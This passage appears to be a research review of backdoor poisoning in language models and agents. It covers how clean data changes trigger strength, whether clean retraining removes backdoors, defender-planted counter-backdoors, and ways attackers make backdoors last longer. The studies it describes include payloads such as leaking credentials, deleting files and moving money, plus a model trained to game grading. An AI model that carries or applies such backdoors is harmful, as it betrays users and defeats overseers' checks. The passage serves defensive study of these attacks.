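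In their main experiment, they told a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German. They then had it continue lists of numbers for users with a particular first name, which served as the trigger. The lists contained no German, but a model trained on another model's output can pick up its traits even from data that seem unrelated to those traits, provided both models started from the same weights. The clean examples were number lists that the ordinary Qwen3-8B wrote for users with other names or no name.

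After training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the student model never answered ordinary questions in German. When the team added 100,000 clean lists, the model answered in German 72 percent of the time if the question included the trigger name, and never if it didn't. Extra training can't explain the change, because the same 5,000 lists had no effect when the team trained on them for as many steps as the full mixture, and 100,000 poisoned lists without clean data produced German in at most 4 percent of responses.

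| Training task | Behaviour tested with the trigger | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing number lists | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Naming birds | Takes on a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gaming the grading of small tasks | Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Classifying images of digits | Labels other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the bird experiment, the poisoned answers were archaic bird names and the clean ones were names still in use. The team kept 600 poisoned examples and added 20,000 clean ones. The persona figures are probably too high, because another language model scored the responses, and when a person checked 220 that it had marked as showing the persona, only 55.5 percent clearly did.

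The misalignment experiment kept its training set at 970 examples and replaced poisoned examples with clean ones, so it didn't strictly test dilution. That makes the result more surprising, since about 194 poisoned examples did more harm than 970. But the increase was modest, and an untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3 percent of the time.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned number lists, the task and the trigger name always occur together, so the student could learn to link the German teacher's influence to either one. It tends to link it to the task, which is a much larger feature of each example than a name. The student then doesn't show the influence in ordinary conversation, where there are no number lists. In clean lists, the task occurs without the German influence, so adding them leads the student to link the influence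 to the name instead.

For *p* poisoned and *c* clean examples, the model predicts that the student will show a fraction *L* of the teacher's trait when the trigger appears in conversation:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *B*/*p* + *B*/(*A* + *qc*))

Here *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a perfect match with the poisoned task. *A* and *B* set how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. The team set them to 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is about 3 percent. Adding 5,000 matching clean examples raises it to 63 percent, and adding 100,000 instead raises it to 76 percent, close to the 77 percent ceiling. Unrelated clean data leaves *L* at 3 percent however much the developer adds.

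The formula fits the general shape of the results but not every result. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, learned to answer in German when trained on about 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean data, which the formula can't explain.

Agents may not show the same effect, because their poisoned data usually contain the payload and the tests use the same kind of task as that data. An agent that linked the payload to shopping in general would still carry it out in a shopping test. The digit experiment supports this reasoning. Its poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4, marked with a white patch as the trigger and labelled as 7. On new images of those digits, the patch worked almost every time, with or without clean data. The clean data mattered only for digits never shown with the patch. If agents behave similarly, clean examples might matter most when an agent encounters the trigger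 in an unfamiliar task, such as work on a new code repository.

### Which clean data matters

Clarke and colleagues also replaced the clean examples in the misalignment experiment with other data, keeping the poisoned share at 20 percent.

| Clean data | Misaligned answers with the trigger |
|---|---|
| Ordinary answers to the same kind of task | 15.7% |
| General instructions | 9.7% |
| Coding instructions | 8.8% |
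| Science and logic questions | 7.6% |
| Maths word problems | 6.0% |
| None (poison only) | 6.7% |

The closest match had by far the largest effect. In the German experiment, general instructions alone produced no German, but they didn't cancel the effect of matching examples. Replacing half of the clean number lists with instructions lowered the rate of German answers from 34 percent to 28 or 10 percent, depending on who wrote the training answers.

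This distinction helps explain the agent results. The general conversations that Yang and colleagues added resembled neither the poisoned trajectories nor the trigger, so they were unlikely to strengthen the backdoor or contradict it. The clean conversations in *SilentCall* closely resembled the poisoned ones and made the backdoor more selective. An experiment that reports only how much clean data it added, and not how closely that data resembled the poisoned data, leaves out important information.

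Clean examples that contain the trigger but show normal behaviour should weaken the backdoor, and Yang and colleagues suspected this had happened with their broader clothing trigger. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily add such examples on purpose.

Enough clean data, even matching clean data, can weaken the effect of a very small amount of poisoned data. With 500 poisoned number lists and 25,000 clean ones, Clarke and colleagues found that the share of answers in German peaked at 10 and 24 percent in two runs. With 200,000 clean lists, the peaks were 0 and 2 percent. They link this drop to the number of poisoned examples in each batch, the group of examples a model processes before adjusting its weights, because the effect faded once the average fell below one.

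That can't be the whole explanation, because with 1,500 poisoned lists the peak stayed between 42 and 62 percent even with 400,000 clean lists, when the average batch contained only about half a poisoned example. The same degree of dilution had nearly eliminated the backdoor with 500 poisoned lists. Extra clean data may therefore help a developer only when the attacker has barely enough poisoned data.

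## Does later training on clean data remove the backdoor?

Later training on clean data can greatly weaken an agent's backdoor but seldom removes it completely. In two early tests it had almost no effect, but in an October 2026 test it cut the attack success rate from 100 percent to 20 percent or less. Retraining on examples that contain a trigger seems to work better, even if the defender has to invent the trigger.

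The question goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the next. They then tried to remove the backdoor with supervised safety training, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, none of these methods worked reliably. Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so that similar inputs no longer set off the bad behaviour. Researchers have since asked whether backdoors in agents also persist through later training.

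### Two tests in which clean data did little

In *BadAgent*, Wang and colleagues used half of their original data to implant a backdoor and a separate 30 percent to retrain the agent on clean examples. The clean set had roughly 58 trajectories for operating-system tasks and 105 for shopping. They retrained three models on each task, both with and without knowing which layers the attacker had changed. In all 12 cases, the attack success rate was between 90 and 100 percent after retraining. It never fell by more than 6 percentage points, a difference of one or two tests.

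The retraining hardly changed the agents' performance on clean tasks either. The average share of correct steps rose by at most about 3 percentage points. The retraining may have used too few examples to have much effect.

Boisvert and colleagues retrained their customer-service agents on more clean data, using 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 examples, and the attack success rate stayed above 90 percent. Only 70 examples in each set came from airline customer service, where they tested the agents, and the rest were general examples of tool use. When they retrained with LoRA on 500 or 1,000 examples, the attack success rate was 100 percent.

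The 3-billion-parameter agent leaked data in only 55 percent of airline tests right after poisoning. If the team retrained that same agent on clean data, the attack success rate above 90 percent afterward means that clean training made the backdoor work better on airline tasks, which is puzzling.

The web agent was retrained on clean data from the same collection as the poisoned data, with the malicious samples removed. This was the closest match between clean and poisoned data in either study, and the attack success rate stayed at 100 percent. But the poisoned set had included the clean originals, so the agent had already trained on those pages, and retraining on them gave it little to correct.

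None of the clean data in these tests contained the trigger, so the agents practised normal behaviour only in situations where they already behaved normally.

### A test in which clean data did a lot

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, got a very different result with coding agents. They implanted a backdoor that sends a file of credentials to the attacker, using 2,345 triggered examples and a clean counterpart for each. To simulate a developer unaware of the backdoor, they then fine-tuned the agents on 5,000 clean trajectories from other coding tasks, followed by reinforcement learning on 1,600 tasks.

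| Parameters | ASR after implanting | ASR after clean fine-tuning | ASR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each figure comes from 100 recorded tasks, each cut off after the trigger had appeared. The team had the agent write its next response and checked whether that response contained the payload.

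Clean fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the drop in attack success rate (ASR), and reinforcement learning didn't remove what remained of the backdoor. That isn't surprising, because the practice tasks didn't contain the trigger, so the agent wasn't led to leak anything and lose reward for it. Boisvert and colleagues also found that rewarding their agents for completing tasks left the ASR about the same.

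The size of the drop is less certain than it looks in the table. In an earlier version of the experiment, which divided the data differently and allowed some overlap between the sets, the ASR after clean fine-tuning was 40 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and 49 percent for the 3-billion-parameter one. In that version, reinforcement learning raised the larger model's ASR from 51 to 70 percent when the trigger came at the earliest point in the task. Zhan and colleagues don't know why the ASR rose or whether it would rise again.

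Further training on the same clean data had little effect. Another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 trajectories lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's attack success rate from 20 to 17 percent. The team then switched to 4,871 trajectories the model hadn't seen, and the rate fell to 2 percent after 3,100 more updates. A parallel run on the old data was still at 16 percent, but the team stopped it after 800 updates. The new trajectories were also failed attempts at their tasks, whereas the old ones were successes, so novelty may not be the only reason for the difference.

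### Why the same kind of training had such different effects

Zhan and colleagues describe what a single step of clean training does to a backdoor. Let *L* be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model gives the payload a high probability after the trigger. Let *g*_b be the gradient of that loss, meaning the direction in which changing the weights would increase it fastest, and let *g*_c be the corresponding gradient for the clean data. With learning rate η, the loss after one clean step is approximately

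*L*_new ≈ *L* − η (*g*_b · *g*_c)

Clean training raises the backdoor loss, and so weakens the backdoor, if the product in brackets is negative, and strengthens the backdoor if the product is positive. The product was negative in all three of their models before clean fine-tuning began, which fits the drop that followed. But the formula describes only one small step, and the gradients change as training goes on.

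Clean training can leave a backdoor in place for any of three reasons. The model may have already learned the clean data, as the web agent had, so the clean gradient is small. The clean data and the backdoor may depend on unrelated changes to the weights, so training on the clean data has little effect on the backdoor. Or the learning rate may be low, which makes every step small.

The learning rate probably explains much of the gap between the two teams' results. When Boisvert and colleagues retrained all the weights of their customer-service agents, they used a tenth of the rate they had used to implant the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues retrained their coding agents at 50 times that lower rate and made about 3,000 updates, compared with roughly 310 for the largest customer-service set. Multiplying the rate by the number of updates gives a crude estimate of how far training could move the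 weights. The product is about 0.0003 for the customer-service agents and 0.15 for the coding agents, nearly 500 times as much.

Raising the learning rate can also damage an agent's skills, so developers can't rely on that alone. It is hard to tell whether this happened in the coding experiment, because the agents already solved few tasks before clean fine-tuning. The 30-billion-parameter model solved 34 percent of its test tasks before the team implanted the backdoor, 7 percent afterward, and 5 percent after clean fine-tuning.

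### Examples that contain a trigger

Clean examples that contain the trigger work against the backdoor directly, because making the normal action more probable there makes the payload less probable.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of clean data in language models that weren't agents. They gave each model eight backdoors, such as switching to French, writing in capitals or producing a fixed sentence. To remove one, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text, inserting that backdoor's trigger into 1 percent of the samples and leaving the rest of each text unchanged. This was easily enough to remove the backdoor. If each sample filled one training sequence, the model saw about 200 samples with the trigger among some 20,000.

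As a control, they trained the same models for 20 steps on text without any triggers, and the backdoors worked as well as before. This training was gentle, though by the crude measure above it was about twice as forceful as the customer-service retraining. A run of the same length with a few hundred well-chosen examples did remove the backdoor.

Removing one backdoor often disabled others too. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to ignore the trigger for German also stopped the trigger for French from working. Removing either of the backdoors that changed capitalization had the same effect on the French trigger. Bouger and colleagues measured how each removal changed the model's internal activity and found that a second backdoor disappeared when removing the first caused changes close to those needed to remove the second directly.

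This might help a defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger. But all eight triggers were strings of three unusual words, so the models may have learned to ignore strings of that sort. The backdoors that produced a fixed sentence also survived almost every removal aimed at something else, and an agent's payload is often a fixed command, which is more like a fixed sentence than a change of language.

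### Planting a second backdoor in an agent

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried a similar defence on agents. The defender plants their own backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the agent to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the attacker's unknown backdoor.

All the experiments used Qwen3-8B in simulated office, banking and everyday tasks. The triggers were facts about the user or the request, such as the user's location or the language they wrote in. The payloads included deleting files, transferring money and changing a password. The paper doesn't give the number of training examples, but the published training steps imply about 1,700 to 2,000 examples for each of the attacker's backdoors, with half of those examples poisoned.

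The team ran 115 experiments in which the defender's trigger and payload both differed from the attacker's. The defender's backdoor failed to install in 15 of them. The other 100 show what happened to the attacker's backdoor before the defender tried to unlearn anything.

| Outcome | What the attacker's trigger did afterwards | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | Produced the original payload in under 5% of tests, and the agent usually no longer recognised it | 56 |
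| Redirected | Produced the original payload in at most 5% of tests, but the agent still recognised it | 19 |
| Partly surviving | Fell between the other categories | 10 |
| Persistent | Produced the original payload in at least 50% of tests | 15 |

The label "redirected" is stronger than the figures support. The attacker's trigger set off the defender's payload almost every time in the clearest cases, but it did so in at least half of tests in only 8 of the 19 cases. In many of the others, the agent recognised the trigger and then carried on normally. Some backdoors in the "erased" group also set off the defender's payload, even though the agent no longer announced the trigger.

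A defender who checks only for the original payload would count redirection as a success. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes a related problem in text classifiers, where unlearning can attach the trigger to a different class instead of making it harmless. In the agent experiments, the defender's payloads came from the same list of harmful actions as the attacker's, whereas a real defender would presumably choose a harmless action.

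When both triggers were of the same type, for example two languages, the attacker's backdoor never fully persisted. The agent either lost it or redirected it. The design of the examples may have caused this. In every poisoned example, the agent wrote a phrase announcing that it had found a trigger, and triggers of the same type shared one phrase, so training the agent to follow that phrase with the defender's payload would displace the attacker's payload. A real attacker has no reason to include an announcement, so this result may not hold for real backdoors.

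### Recognising a trigger without acting on it

The announcements let Huang, Puri and colleagues measure whether the agent recognised a trigger separately from whether it carried out the payload. In the next stage, they trained the agent to stop responding to the defender's trigger. It learned either to do the user's task as if the trigger weren't there, or to point out the trigger, decline the malicious action and then do the task.

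Both methods worked on the defender's own backdoor, which disappeared in 37 of 40 runs and had an attack success rate of 1 or 2 percent in the other three. The agents that learned to decline still recognised the trigger every time, so an agent can stop acting on a trigger without losing the ability to recognise it.

The attacker's backdoor usually disappeared too, although the defender never used the attacker's trigger. Its attack success rate was below 5 percent in 21 of 22 runs with the first method and 14 of 18 with the second. In many of these runs, the attacker's backdoor had already weakened or vanished before the team planted the defender's backdoor, so the results don't show how often either method removes a backdoor that is still at full strength.

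The team also looked inside one agent after this treatment, using a method that estimates which words each layer is steering the model towards. The agent behaved normally when it encountered the attacker's trigger, but words related to the trigger still appeared in its middle layers. The backdoor might therefore be easy to revive, but nobody tested this. Before the treatment, the same words had also appeared when the agent was given a harmless input of the same type, so they aren't clear evidence that it still detected the trigger itself.

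### What the missing control leaves open

The language-model experiment directly compared training on ordinary clean data with targeted retraining. For short runs, it supports the conclusion that ordinary clean data leaves backdoors in place and targeted retraining removes them. The agent experiments provide weaker support, because Huang, Puri and colleagues didn't retrain any backdoored agent on ordinary clean data alone.

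Planting the defender's backdoor also took substantial training, with normal trajectories making up half of the data. If the dataset was as large as the attacker's, this training was more than 100 times as intense as the customer-service retraining, measured crudely as learning rate times number of updates. By the same measure, it was within a factor of about three of the clean fine-tuning that cut the coding agents' ASR to between 7 and 20 percent. Many of the 56 erased backdoors might therefore have disappeared under ordinary training of the same intensity.

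The defender's trigger may still have helped, particularly in the unlearning stage. Researchers could measure how much by training copies of one backdoored agent for the same number of updates at the same learning rate, with the defender's trigger in the data for only some of the copies.

### Several backdoors in one agent

An attacker can also install several backdoors at once. Huang, Puri and colleagues put two, three or four into the same agent, then planted the defender's backdoor. It erased 28 of the attacker's 78 backdoors, or 36 percent, compared with 56 percent when the attacker's backdoors were installed alone. Most of the additional backdoors that survived were redirected or only partly working. The 78 results aren't independent, because many come from the same agents.

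Unlearning the defender's backdoor afterwards brought the attack success rate below 5 percent in 19 of 21 cases. The team also tested an easier version in which the defender knows one of the attacker's triggers and trains the agent to ignore it. This disabled the other backdoors in the same agent in 52 of 60 cases. Unlearning a trigger based on the user's network address did the least to remove the others. A defender who removes one backdoor therefore can't assume that the agent is clean.

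### Does a small dose make a backdoor easier to remove?

The backdoors that best survived clean retraining all came from large doses of poison. In *BadAgent*, as far as its labels show, poison made up at least half of the data used to implant the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 50 percent for customer service (about 2,000 trajectories) and 25 percent for web navigation (about 11,000 samples). They also gave a customer-service agent an ASR of 97 percent with only 100 trajectories, but they didn't retrain that agent on clean data. None of the other studies in this section tested whether a backdoor from such a small dose survives retraining either.

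A large dose of poisoned data doesn't guarantee that a backdoor survives clean training, since half of the examples that implanted the coding agents' backdoors contained the payload. Survival seems to depend on how strongly the model links the trigger to the payload. Zhan and colleagues measured this with the backdoor loss, which can keep falling after the attack success rate reaches 100 percent. In their 7-billion-parameter model, the loss was about 0.00002 after implanting, so the model gave the payload a probability of more than 99.9 percent.

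They made versions of this model with stronger and weaker backdoors and gave them all the same clean fine-tuning. Afterwards, the weakest had an ASR of 23 percent and the strongest up to 95 percent. An attacker who controls the model before release can therefore make a backdoor last longer by strengthening it. But the team varied the strength by training the model further, not by changing the number of poisoned examples, so the result supports only an indirect argument about how that number matters. If fewer examples leave a weaker backdoor, clean training should remove it more easily.

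Whether a backdoor survives can also depend on the content of the poisoned examples. Huang, Puri and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived the defender's training with ASRs of 54 to 77 percent, and implanted them again using trajectories written by a different model. Both the old and new versions worked every time at first, but the same training erased four of the five new ones. Five cases are too few for a firm result, but they suggest that two backdoors with the same initial ASR, taught with the same amount of poison, can differ greatly in how long they last.

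The results with large amounts of poisoned data therefore apply most directly to attackers who publish a whole model. If an attacker only slips 100 trajectories into a developer's data, the backdoor may not survive the developer's later training on new tasks.
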